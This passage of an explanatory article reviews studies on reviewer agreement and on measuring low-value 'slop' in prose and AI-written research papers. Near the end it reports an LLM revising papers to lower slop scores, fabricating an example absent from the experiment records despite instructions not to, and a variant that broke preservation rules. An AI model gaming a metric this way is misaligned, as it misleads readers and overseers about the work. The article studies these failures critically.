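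Agreement is similarly low for grant applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a single reviewer's reliability was between 0.17 and 0.37. In its own data, 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, still below the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good.

One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports very high agreement among experts reviewing European research grant applications, even before they discussed them. But most of these applications scored highly, which can make agreement look better than it is. If nearly every application deserves a score of around 90 out of 100, reviewers can give similar scores without being able to tell which application is best.

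### Why reviewers disagree

Cortes and Lawrence divide the score $y_{ij}$ that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the score common to all the paper's reviewers, $b_j$ is how generous reviewer $j$ is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the part particular to this reviewer's view of this paper. On the 2014 scores, they estimated the variances of the three parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Differences in generosity therefore account for less than a tenth of the variation. Once the organisers correct for them, half of the remaining variation is common to a paper's reviewers and half is particular to each reviewer's view of the paper.

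They call the second half subjective, but it may not all be opinion. Each reviewer scores a paper only once, so the data can't distinguish a settled view about what matters from a careless reading. The common half isn't necessarily objective either, because a prejudice that all reviewers share would be part of $f_i$.

Half may also be too optimistic. The reliability of an average of $k$ independent reviewers depends on the reliability $r$ of one reviewer:

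$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.75, and two committees' average scores should correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55, which corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29. (Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.55 as consistent with their estimate of one half, but they are comparing averages with individual scores.) Huang gets 0.26 to 0.32 for 2021 by the same method. Discussion could explain the gap here too, if members of a committee influence one another but not the other committee. A single-reviewer reliability of about 0.3 is also close to Bornmann and colleagues' figure for journals.

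At 0.3, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.56, and it takes seven to reach 0.75. How much the extra reviewers help depends on why people disagree:

- *Harshness* averages out, but organisers can also correct for it without extra reviewers if each person scores several papers.
- *Chance*, such as tiredness or a misread table, averages out too.
- *Different values* don't go away. If half the field prizes theory and the other half prizes results, more reviewers give a better estimate of the average opinion, but there is still no agreement for that average to represent.
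- *Shared mistakes* don't average out at all. If every reviewer is too impressed by equations, a hundred of them will be as wrong as three.

Disagreement is harder to handle when only one reviewer knows enough to see a problem. Some area chairs in 2021 reported that one committee had found a serious problem, such as very similar earlier work, that the other had missed. Liu and colleagues found that 81 percent of the issues in a paper's reviews were raised by only one reviewer. Adding a reviewer therefore makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem the others missed, but averaging the scores can hide it. Suppose one reviewer recognises cosine decay in the invented paper and gives it 3, while two others give it 6. The average is 5, and each further reviewer who doesn't recognise the schedule and gives it 6 raises the average. The committee would do better to let the first reviewer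 explain the problem.

Choosing specialists as reviewers may not reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that experts in an application's subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps specialists notice more things to disagree about.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer a checklist of common criticisms that an LLM has checked against the paper. In a study with 20 people, this roughly halved the error in their ranking of papers, measured against the ranking from NeurIPS 2021. But the checklist includes only criticisms that can be settled from the paper alone. Nothing in the invented paper shows that its schedule is old, so the checklist would leave out its main defect.

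### Citations as a check on scores

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that agree only because both accept the papers with the most references. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of LLMs reviewed papers more consistently than people did, but that doesn't show the LLMs were right either, because models that have learned from similar text may well share preferences, including one for polish.

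Cortes and Lawrence therefore compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. They took the logarithm of the counts so that a few highly cited papers wouldn't dominate the result. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

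Cortes and Lawrence go a little too far when they conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. A correlation of 0.22 is weak. Within the accepted group, the correlation was likely to be weak anyway, because the committees had already used the scores to choose these papers, which left only a narrow range of scores. For the same reason, height may not predict success very well among professional basketball players, although it matters a great deal for who becomes one. The rejected group is also missing nearly half of the rejected papers, because Cortes and Lawrence couldn't find them.

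Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with citations and predicted them better than the reviewers' quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers and that such papers attract more citations, in which case citation counts partly reflect presentation.

According to *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, the journal's decisions correctly separated articles with high and low citation impact 71 percent of the time, even though individual reviewers agreed poorly. Its editors seem to have made good use of conflicting advice, perhaps because they had chosen reviewers with different kinds of expertise. But publication in the journal may itself have brought the accepted articles more readers, and so more citations.

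Citation counts are at best a rough check on whether a paper contributed anything to its field. Researchers sometimes cite a paper to criticise it, or only because others cite it. A correct result in a small field may get very few citations, so a low count is weak evidence that a paper contributed nothing.

### Whether reviewers agree more about bad papers

To detect slop, reviewers only have to agree on which papers are nearly worthless, which sounds easier than agreeing on which are excellent.

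The split between accepted and rejected papers at NeurIPS can't show which kind is easier to agree about. In 2021 the committees confirmed 85 percent of each other's rejections but only 49 percent of each other's acceptances. Random committees with the same acceptance rate would have confirmed 77 percent of rejections and 23 percent of acceptances, so in both cases the real committees got about 35 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That percentage has to be the same for rejections and acceptances when there are only two possible decisions and the committees have equal acceptance rates.

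Moving the dividing line is more informative. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened if NeurIPS had been more or less selective. Their measure of improvement over chance is practically the same as kappa:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or other special attention | 3.1% | 8% |
| All except the least certain acceptances | 16.0% | 25% |
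| Those actually accepted | 22.7% | 35% |
| Also those that only just missed | 34.4% | 35% |

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for special attention and the other 25, with only 3 in common. Some of this disagreement may be because they also considered which papers would interest a broad audience. Agreement improved at lower cutoffs, then levelled off. The table stops well short of the worst papers, so it doesn't show whether the committees agreed more about those, as one might expect.

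The German medical journal is a counterexample, at least for reviewers' recommendations. When one reviewer recommended rejecting a paper, the other agreed only about 31 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent expected by chance.

The lowest quality score at NeurIPS 2014 also didn't distinguish an empty paper from a wrong one. It meant "Trivial or wrong or known", so two reviewers who gave it might have thought a paper worthless for completely different reasons. Only "trivial" and "known" describe a paper like the invented one.

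One question on the 2014 review form came closer to measuring slop. It asked reviewers whether a paper could have a major impact on part of the community, or was incremental "even though it may be technically correct and well executed". Agreement between the two committees was poor, with a correlation of only 0.27, about half as high as for the quality scores. Part of the difference is probably because the question allowed only two answers, which throws away information. Some incremental papers are also useful, so the question isn't exactly about slop. But it provides the most direct evidence from either experiment on whether reviewers can agree that a correct paper offers little.

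### What noisy ratings do to a measure of slop

Suppose somebody invents a good measure of slop and tests it against reviewers' ratings. Noise in the ratings will make the measure look worse than it is. If the errors in the measure and the ratings are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of measure} \times \text{reliability of ratings}}$$

Statisticians call this *attenuation*. Take a measure that always gives the same result for the same paper, so that its reliability is 1, and whose true correlation with the quality that reviewers are trying to rate is 0.8. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be

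$$0.8 \times \sqrt{1 \times 0.4} \approx 0.51$$

Even a perfect measure could have a correlation of at most 0.63 with these ratings. The same limit applies to people's labels for sloppy passages and to ICLR scores, if they are about as reliable.

If a perfectly repeatable measure has an observed correlation of 0.2 with reviewers' ratings, dividing by 0.63 raises it to only about 0.32, so noise in the ratings isn't the main problem. The corrected figure still describes how well the measure predicts what reviewers think on average, which may differ from what the paper is worth. Correcting for noise can't show whether a measure captures the quality it is named after, which is a question of *construct validity*.

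The formula also fails if the measure and the reviewers make the same mistakes. An LLM judge and a hurried reviewer might both give high marks to fluent papers that lack substance. Their scores would then agree more closely than the formula predicts, and the judge would seem better at recognising quality than it is.

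## Measuring slop in passages of text

A measure of slop has construct validity if it captures slop and not something that merely tends to accompany it. Counting a paper's equations is perfectly reliable, since it gives the same result every time. But the count would have little construct validity as a measure of mathematical depth, because decorative equations count as much as useful ones. A good correlation isn't enough either, since it can disappear. Polished prose was linked to good research until weak authors could easily get polish too.

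Shaib and colleagues tried to build a valid measure for ordinary prose, starting from what people mean by "slop".

### From definitions to labels

They asked 19 people to define slop and list its characteristics. Most worked in natural language processing, machine learning or writing, and 11 had met the word before in connection with AI. Nine of the 19 mentioned irrelevance, and seven each mentioned factual errors and repetition. The researchers sorted the answers into seven codes under three themes:

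| Theme | Code | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words that convey little |
| | Relevance | Material that doesn't serve the question or task |
| Information quality | Factuality | False or misleading claims |
| | Bias | One-sidedness, or no point of view where the text needs one |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
| | Coherence | Ideas that don't follow from one another |
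| | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly formal language |

Their example of irrelevance is a reply to someone who wants to run a faster marathon. The reply lists real health benefits of running, but these don't help the person run faster.

Three professional copy-editors then applied the codes to news articles and to short LLM answers to real search queries. Journalists wrote some of the articles, and LLMs such as GPT-4o wrote the rest, sometimes with instructions to avoid obvious signs of AI writing. Each editor read 71 articles and 41 answers, including 45 articles and 10 answers that all three read. They first said whether a text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages and assigned each passage one or more codes.

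### Agreement about passages and about whole texts

The editors largely agreed about which passages of the news articles were bad. Depending on the pair, 65 to 80 percent of what one editor highlighted overlapped with what the other highlighted, regardless of the codes they chose. These figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat, because one editor marked more than three times as many passages per article as another, which makes overlap likely, and because the scoring procedure counts it as full agreement when neither editor marks anything.

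The annotators agreed much less about whether an article was slop. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, so one pair agreed less often than expected by chance. Shaib and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.42. They consider it fairer because kappa can be misleadingly low when a label is rare.

The two statistics have the same form but estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa assumes that each person guesses at their usual rate, while AC1 assumes that there is little lucky agreement when nearly all texts belong to one category. If $\pi$ is the average share of texts labelled slop, its expected agreement is $2\pi(1-\pi)$. Take the two reviewers from the previous section, who each called 10 of 100 papers slop and had 5 in common. They agreed on 90 percent of papers, which gave a kappa of 0.44, but

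$$\mathrm{AC}_1 = \frac{0.90 - 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{1 - 2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.72}{0.82} \approx 0.88$$

The high AC1 mostly reflects agreement about papers that neither rater called slop. Of the 15 papers that at least one rater called slop, they agreed on only 5.

Rarity doesn't explain much of the copy-editors' disagreement, however, because they called about 34 percent of the articles slop. If both copy-editors in the best pair used the label at that rate, a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.42 both mean they agreed on about 68 percent of articles. Labels assigned at random at the same rate would agree on 55 percent. Agreement was even lower when Shaib and colleagues included the answers to search queries.

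### Slop without factual errors

Shaib and colleagues next tested which codes predicted an editor's overall verdict. Across all the texts, every code did, and the strongest predictors were relevance, density and tone. The two kinds of text differed, though. For answers to queries, factual errors and faults of structure mattered most. For news articles, neither was a significant predictor:

| Code | Agreement on news articles (AC1) | Significant predictor of slop in news |
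|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.76 | No |
| Bias | 0.67 | Yes |
| Structure | 0.51 | No |
| Density | 0.45 | Yes |
| Coherence | 0.39 | Yes |
| Relevance | 0.22 | Yes |
| Tone | 0.20 | Yes |

So experienced editors do call writing slop for reasons other than factual errors, including that it is padded or beside the point. This is good evidence that people recognise slop without error as a distinct fault, at least in news. It doesn't show that errors leave readers of news unmoved. A non-significant result can come from too little data, and an editor who spends 10 to 15 minutes on an article will miss errors that take longer to check. (All three did catch a quotation that a real climate scientist apparently never gave.)

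The table also shows a problem for measuring slop in research. The editors agreed most on factuality, the code that matters least for a paper with no errors, and less on relevance and density, which are closer to what such a paper lacks.

The result is also partly circular. Before they started, the editors read a guide that defined slop as some combination of generic, wordy, inaccurate and irrelevant text, so it isn't surprising that the texts they marked for these faults were often ones they had called slop. The guide also told them to highlight passages in texts they had called slop, although they could highlight passages in other texts too. The predictors of slop also differed between editors. Density was the only significant predictor of one editor's verdicts, and no code significantly predicted another's.

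### What automatic measures count

Shaib and colleagues looked for an existing automatic measure for each code. They found several, but none they considered reliable for relevance, factuality, coherence or tone.

*Mean surprisal* is their first measure of density. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The less likely the word, the higher its surprisal. For a text of $n$ words, the mean is

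$$\bar{s} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

This resembles the earlier formula for how much a claim rules out, but it applies to words instead of claims, and the difference matters. Compare two sentences:

- Training starts fast and slows down later.
- Gravel seldom teapot nine the purple axis.

Suppose a model gives each word of the first sentence a probability of 1/16 and each word of the second a probability of 1/4,096. The first sentence then has a mean surprisal of 4 bits per word and the second has 12 bits, so the meaningless sentence appears to carry three times as much information per word.

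Shaib and colleagues, who use the old model GPT-2, interpret the measure the opposite way, treating a higher mean as a sign of *lower* density. This lowers the score of the purple axis example, but it also lowers the score of a sentence that reports an unexpected finding. Neither interpretation works, because unpredictable words can come from new information, an odd style or nonsense. The invented paper's "harmonic rate modulation" is presumably less predictable than "cosine decay", but it means the same thing.

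Their second measure, *propositional density*, approximates the number of ideas per word. It is the number of verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, with some adjustments, divided by the total number of words. Before adjustments, "Accuracy fell from 76 to 40 percent" scores 3/7, or 0.43. "Modern frameworks increasingly and significantly matter in research" scores 6/8, or 0.75, although it conveys almost no information.

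*Compression ratio* measures repetition. A file-compression program stores repeated strings only once, so repetitive text shrinks more. If a text of 10,000 characters shrinks to 2,500, the ratio is 4. But a careful paper may also repeat a technical term a hundred times, because using synonyms would confuse readers.

*Syntactic templates* are repeated sequences of parts of speech. "Dr. Smith, a researcher at Oxford University, found" and "Professor Johnson, a scientist at Cambridge University, discovered" share few words but have the same grammatical pattern. The template rate is the number of such templates divided by the length of the text. Here too, the methods sections of good papers are often formulaic, which makes them easier to compare.

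Shaib and colleagues combined these with other measures, such as length and readability, in a statistical model that predicted the editors' verdicts. They assessed it by the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are slop, and *recall* is the share of slop that the model flags. Flagging more texts usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the area summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an area about equal to the share of slop in the data. The model scored 0.52 for news, where that share was 0.25, and 0.55 for answers, where it was 0.27.

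That is clearly better than guessing, but about half of what such a model flags would be false alarms. Shaib and colleagues say they want to validate the measures in combination, not separately. This seems risky, because a combination can predict the verdicts even when its parts don't measure what they are named for. For example, if the slop in one collection happens to have longer sentences, a readability formula will detect it there but miss slop in a collection where the sentences aren't longer.

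### LLMs that read the copy-editors' guide

An LLM can at least respond to what a text means, so Shaib and colleagues gave three of them the copy-editors' guide and asked for the same verdicts:

| Model | Texts called slop | Precision | Recall | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

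The LLMs labeled far fewer texts as slop than the editors did. When GPT-5 flagged a text, the human label was also slop 38 percent of the time, hardly more than if it had picked texts at random. GPT-5 was also poor at finding the passages the editors had highlighted, and giving it worked examples barely helped. A much smaller model that the team trained for this task did better but still missed most of those passages.

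These results are weaker evidence against the LLMs than they seem. The editors' own kappas on the news articles ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, so a judge with a kappa near zero would not have stood out much among them. Even an excellent judge would score poorly against such noisy labels. The stronger evidence against the LLMs is that all three very rarely labeled text as "slop", which random disagreement wouldn't explain.

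In the revised version of their paper, Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 about one code at a time. It now highlighted passages for density in every article, compared with 32 percent for the human annotators, and for bias in 91 percent, compared with 14 percent. Some of its explanations were compliments, such as "the article stays focused", so a highlight wasn't always a complaint. The number of faults GPT-5 appears to find therefore depends heavily on how it is asked, as with the novelty judges that Sternlicht and colleagues tested.

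### Newer measures of surface style

None of the texts in the study were scientific papers, and the models that wrote and judged them are now at least a year old. More recent measures of slop cover newer models, but some measure less of what readers care about. *Output-Space Search* (2026) describes one of these, the EQ-Bench Slop-Score. Overused words make up 60 percent of the score, contrasts of the form "not X, but Y" 25 percent, and stock three-word phrases 15 percent, so an author could lower it by swapping a few words.

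Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, compared 18 models on 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails and short essays. They counted four things: going over the requested length, starting repeated attempts at a task with the same words, paragraphs of uniform length, and stock constructions. They acknowledge that they didn't measure truth, coherence or usefulness. Some of what they counted isn't a fault, because many of the repeated openings were greetings to the email's recipient.

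The most useful results are about measures that failed. Roongta and colleagues dropped the compression ratio because it didn't separate the models clearly. Lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, was misleading because all 18 models scored higher than the human writing they were compared with in all four types of task. Some of that gap may be because the human texts were short. A commercial AI detector labelled all 18 texts the team submitted as entirely AI-written, so it couldn't rank them by style.

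Public votes did not confirm the ranking either. Visitors to a website compared pairs of texts and picked the sloppier one, but the results were so noisy that they were consistent with all the models being equally sloppy. The website also publishes its own slop score, which combines these votes with the four counts. The ranking of models by this score has a correlation of only 0.21 with the ranking in the paper, although both scores come from the same project and are meant to measure slop.

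### LLM judges and research writing

LLM judges have improved since GPT-5, and a few studies have tried them on research text. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) collected about 3,000 expert judgements of literature reviews on AI topics. Each expert compared two anonymous drafts on a subject they knew, judging literature coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research, and overall usefulness as a starting point. Human drafts won 77 percent of the decisive comparisons with AI drafts on overall usefulness, and also came first on the other four criteria.

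Existing LLM judges ranked the systems quite differently from the experts, with a correlation of 0.467. They did especially badly on structure and research suggestions, the criteria that depend most on having something to say about a field. After Zhao and colleagues calibrated a judge with examples of the experts' choices, the correlation rose to nearly 0.8, about as high as the consistency between experts. That is encouraging, but ranking ten or so sources of drafts is easier than judging a single draft.

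The problem may be partly that LLM judges prefer AI writing, as Sinhahajari and colleagues found when LLMs judged research questions. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar preference in fiction. People rated human and AI stories about equally on most criteria, while an LLM judge gave every AI story full marks for originality.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58 percent of the time. With only ten pairs, the judge's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent. The result doesn't contradict the other studies, because a judge that favours AI writing can still be good at choosing between two AI reports.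 Such a judge would be least reliable when comparing AI research with human research.

These measures would probably all miss the invented paper, because it is clear, on topic and unremarkable in style, and no passage in it shows that its schedule is old. AI-written papers can also have faults that are in the text but not in any one passage. Oh and colleagues argue that each part of such a paper may look plausible while the reasoning that should connect the parts breaks down, and a program that scores a few sentences at a time will miss this.

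## Measuring slop in whole papers

Oh and colleagues look for these breaks by counting missing connections across a whole paper. They define *scientific slop* as recurring failures in the connections that organise a study, support its claims and let readers inspect its methods and evidence. One example is a results table that no other section mentions. They borrow the idea of superficial competence from Kommers and colleagues, but look for missing substance only in the links between a paper's parts. A paper whose parts all fit together isn't scientific slop by this definition, even if it contributes nothing.

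### Six things to count

Their six measures fall into three groups:

| Group | Measure | What they count | They flag it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Cross-section references | Sections, and labelled figures, tables, equations and similar objects | No other section refers to it |
| Structure | Redundancy | Sentences of at least eight words | At least half of its words are in eight-word sequences that an earlier section already used |
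| Argument | Argument graph | Key claims in the introduction | Its best supporting sentence comes after it |
| Argument | Citation isolation | Sentences with citations in the introduction and related work | It cites one work and doesn't link it to another |
| Artifacts | Figure exposition | Six kinds of explanatory material, such as a notation key or numbered stages | The diagram of the method contains it |
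| Artifacts | Evidence gap | The paper itself, if it has a table of results | It shows no example input, output or case anywhere |

The score for each measure is the share of units that they flag:

$$s = \frac{\text{flagged units}}{\text{all units}}$$

Suppose the invented paper has ten objects: five sections, one equation, two tables and two figures. If other sections refer to six of them, the score is the remaining four divided by ten, or 0.4.

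The argument graph is the only measure that tries to follow the reasoning itself. One LLM picks out the key claims in the introduction, which are sentences that assert superiority, a limitation of earlier work or a design choice. A second LLM then estimates how much each other sentence $j$ helps to predict the words of a claim $i$:

$$\text{support}(j \to i) = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{words of } i}\left[\log P(\text{word} \mid j, \text{earlier words}) - \log P(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier words})\right]$$

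The sentence with the highest value counts as the claim's support. But a sentence can make a claim's words more predictable just by using similar vocabulary, and many good writers state a claim first and defend it afterwards.

To get an overall score, Oh and colleagues average the measures within each group and then average the three groups, leaving out any measure that doesn't apply. Suppose the invented paper scores 0.1 for redundancy, 0.5 for the argument graph and 0.6 for citation isolation. It has no diagram of its method, and it reports accuracies without showing a single image, so its evidence gap is 1. Its overall score is

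$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.4 + 0.1}{2} + \frac{0.5 + 0.6}{2} + 1\right) = 0.60$$

Adding one photograph that the program misclassified would close the evidence gap and lower the score to 0.27, but the paper would still be about cosine decay under another name.

### AI papers against accepted human papers

To test the measures, Oh and colleagues built a benchmark of 390 AI-written papers, 143 from FARS and 247 from Agents4Science. They matched each one to a human-written paper, where possible one of the same type and on the same research problem. Every human paper had to have been accepted at a leading venue, and had to either date from 2024 or earlier or have almost no AI-written text according to Pangram. For 120 of the FARS papers, the match is a paper they cite. The Agents4Science matches are looser, and only 196 of the 247 pairs share a research problem.

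*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of matched pairs in which the AI paper gets the higher slop score, with ties counting as half. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen AI paper scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, whether or not the two are matched. Suppose the AI and human papers score 0.6 and 0.4 in one pair, and 0.3 and 0.2 in another. The AI paper scores higher in both pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 1. AUROC is 0.75, because comparing each AI paper with each human paper gives four comparisons, and the AI paper scores higher in all but one (0.3 against 0.4). Guessing gives about 0.5 on either measure.

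The last column of the next table shows the share of AI papers that each method catches if it may wrongly flag only 5 percent of human papers:

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | AUROC | AI papers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, the best text detector tested | 68.7% | 0.683 | 23.8% |
| CycleReviewer, an AI reviewer | 68.5% | 0.689 | 5.4% |
| **All six measures combined** | **85.9%** | **0.854** | **27.2%** |
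| Cross-section references | 90.5% | 0.895 | 64.8% |
| Figure exposition | 80.9% | 0.786 | 36.4% |
| Citation isolation | 79.3% | 0.782 | 44.4% |
| Evidence gap | 76.4% | 0.765 | 0% |
| Redundancy | 72.3% | 0.727 | 46.7% |
| Argument graph | 58.6% | 0.584 | 15.9% |

The combined score is much better than Binoculars at picking the AI paper from a pair. But an editor usually has one paper and no matched human paper, and has to avoid false accusations. In that situation the combined score detects 27.2 percent of AI papers, slightly more than the 23.8 percent that Binoculars detects. The evidence gap may partly explain why the advantage is so small. It is always 0 or 1 and makes up a sixth of the overall score, or a third if the paper has no method diagram, so a good human paper without an example gets a large penalty.

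The comparison methods are also fairly weak. Binoculars was the best of only three text detectors, and the AI reviewers ran on small or old models. Pangram wasn't among the three, and testing it would have been unfair anyway because Oh and colleagues had used it to select some of the human papers.

Counting missing cross-references works better alone than all six measures combined. This could mean that AI systems fail to track how a paper's parts depend on one another, but there are more ordinary explanations. Tang and colleagues explain that FARS drafts its manuscripts section by section, and a system that works this way could easily omit references between sections even if its reasoning is sound. FARS also uses an image generator to draw its method diagrams, so the figure measure may partly reflect how that generator draws.

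The way Oh and colleagues processed the papers may have added to the difference. They took the human papers from their LaTeX source files, where cross-references are marked explicitly, but had to reconstruct 229 of the Agents4Science papers from PDFs. If the reconstruction missed some cross-references, those papers would look worse than they are. For the 18 papers available in both forms, the reconstruction found a median of 20 headings, compared with 21 in the source. This suggests that it found most headings, but doesn't show whether it found the cross-references.

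The argument graph, which comes closest to measuring reasoning, is the weakest of the six at 58.6 percent. The sample of 390 pairs is large enough to distinguish this from guessing, but the margin is small. Either the AI papers order their arguments almost as well as the human papers do, or the measure doesn't capture argument very well. The benchmark can't show which, because its labels record only who wrote each paper.

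The benchmark also compares mostly weak AI papers with successful human ones. All the human papers had been accepted at leading venues, while Agents4Science rejected 199 of its 247 papers and no reviewer gave a FARS paper more than 6 out of 10. A measure that detected only careless writing, by humans or AI, could therefore get a high pairwise accuracy. Separating the effect of authorship from that of selection would require including rejected human papers too.

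### The same counts on conference submissions

Oh and colleagues address part of this problem by applying their measures to ICLR submissions, including rejected ones. Their first sample has 1,177 papers from 2017 to 2025, of which 590 were rejected. They use the FARS pairs to convert each slop score into a probability that an AI wrote the paper. The average probability falls from 26 percent for papers rated 2 to 12 percent for papers rated 9. Rejected papers tended to have higher slop scores than accepted ones in each of the nine years.

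If the score were unrelated to acceptance, the AUROC would be above chance in all nine years only about once in 512 times, so the link is probably real. It also appears in years before ChatGPT, when hardly any authors could have used an LLM to write, and this is the best evidence that the measures capture something other than AI authorship. But the link could be weak, since an AUROC of 0.55 every year would also be above chance. The source files also come from arXiv, where authors can revise a paper after the decision, so some accepted papers may have had extra polishing.

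The second sample has 691 submissions from 2026. Higher slop scores went with lower scores for soundness, presentation and contribution and with lower overall ratings, and all four links were statistically significant. None of the text detectors or AI reviewers did this consistently. However, with about 680 papers a correlation of only 0.08 is significant, so significance alone doesn't make the links strong. (Reviewers' scores are also noisy, which weakens any correlation with them.)

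Oh and colleagues describe both samples as human-written, but they chose the 2026 papers to cover six levels of AI use, including the highest. Papers written mostly by AI might have both higher slop scores and lower ratings, so AI authorship could help explain the link between the two. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Pangram's estimates of AI use didn't show the same consistent link with ratings. Oh and colleagues didn't run the argument graph on the 2026 sample.

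The link with contribution scores is the most relevant one for research slop, but it doesn't show that the measures detect a lack of contribution. Reviewers may give a well-organised paper higher scores for everything, or authors who have something to say may also take more care over their cross-references. Comparing papers with the same presentation score would test the first explanation. The volunteers' reviews of FARS papers could help test the second, because the same system wrote all of those papers. If the ones with the highest slop scores also had the lowest contribution scores, differences between authors couldn't explain the link.

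Oh and colleagues call their six measures an "initial view". They say future work could examine how a study's question, methods and evidence support its conclusions as a whole. Leaving this out is a large limitation for measures that are supposed to capture a paper's reasoning. Oh and colleagues also say their benchmark needs papers from other AI systems and more fields, and they warn that a high score doesn't establish misconduct.

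### When a model tries to fix the flagged passages

Oh and colleagues also asked an LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, to revise the AI papers over three rounds. In several versions, it got only general instructions, such as to improve the paper or respond to a review. In another, called *slop-aware revision*, it got a list of flagged passages with the definition of each fault and advice on fixing it. It didn't have the scoring formula, but the list effectively identified what would lower the score.

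Their own method, SciSlopHarness, adds a check. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, compares every change with the original manuscript, the experiment's output and the code, and reverses any change that these don't support. Comparing the same passages after slop-aware revision and after SciSlopHarness shows what the check does:

- *Redundancy*: One paper repeated a sentence that cited four earlier works. Slop-aware revision removed the repetition along with all four citations. SciSlopHarness removed the repetition and kept them.
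- *Cross-section references*: No other section mentioned a table showing that a method worked at several settings. Slop-aware revision filled the conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures. SciSlopHarness added one reference, at the claim that the table supports, and said what the table shows.
- *Evidence gap*: One paper had no example of the questions it tested. Slop-aware revision invented one about a falling rubber ball, with answers that appear nowhere in the experiment's records. SciSlopHarness stated that the paper had no individual examples.

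The invented example is the worst of these changes. The model had explicit instructions not to fabricate experiments or numbers, but its example made a vague paper partly false, and the paper's evidence gap fell from 1 to 0.

Oh and colleagues judged each method by how close it brought the AI papers to the average human score. In the table, 0 is the human average and a positive number means more slop. Claude Code, a programming assistant that got only general instructions, came closest of the methods they compared with their own:

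| Measure | Before revision | Claude Code | Slop-aware revision | SciSlopHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | +0.399 | +0.191 | −0.400 | +0.100 |
| Cross-section references | +0.201 | +0.180 | −0.660 | +0.078 |
| Argument graph | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.048 |
| Citation isolation | +0.289 | +0.188 | −0.411 | +0.085 |
| Figure exposition | +0.265 | +0.265 | +0.265 | +0.089 |
| Evidence gap | +0.427 | +0.372 | +0.372 | +0.119 |
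| **Total distance from 0** | **1.780** | **1.395** | **2.307** | **0.519** |

SciSlopHarness leaves a total gap 63 percent smaller than Claude Code does. The comparison is partly unfair, because only SciSlopHarness could edit images and because a paper's evidence gap counts as half closed if the paper states that it has no examples. Without the two affected measures, the figure is still 59 percent.

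The sizes of the numbers are harder to explain. A share can't be less than 0, so a result 0.400 below the human average means the human average is at least 0.400. Taken literally, at least 40 percent of the sentences in accepted human papers would be mostly copied from earlier sections, which is hard to believe. Perhaps Oh and colleagues rescaled the numbers. It seems safer to rely on the order of the methods than on the exact numbers.

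Slop-aware revision gave the papers lower slop scores than the human ones on three measures, so it would rank above SciSlopHarness on all three if lower scores were treated as better. A separate test of SciSlopHarness without its reviewing model also shows that scores alone can mislead. That version came closer to the human scores than the full method (a distance of 0.11 compared with 0.17), but it broke a rule, such as the requirement to keep every cited work and reported number, in 23 percent of rounds, while the full method broke none.

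This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the idea that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. Careful authors refer back to a table because their argument needs it, so cross-references tend to accompany careful argument. But a model can add cross-references without the argument. Polished prose likewise became a less reliable sign of careful work once it was easy to produce. The six measures may be especially easy to game because Oh and colleagues publish exact counting rules, although secret rules would make the measures harder for others to check.

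Checking revisions against the records prevents the worst of this, but it can't give a paper a contribution. SciSlopHarness doesn't change the method, experiments or results. If it revised the invented paper, it might add a reference to the results table and say how two cited schedules differ. The paper would be tidier but report the same 0.2-point improvement, and an editor who relied on slop scores would have less reason to be suspicious. Oh and colleagues argue that repairing a paper's reasoning is worthwhile even if it makes AI authorship harder to detect. They are right about papers with a real finding, because the repairs make those papers easier to use.

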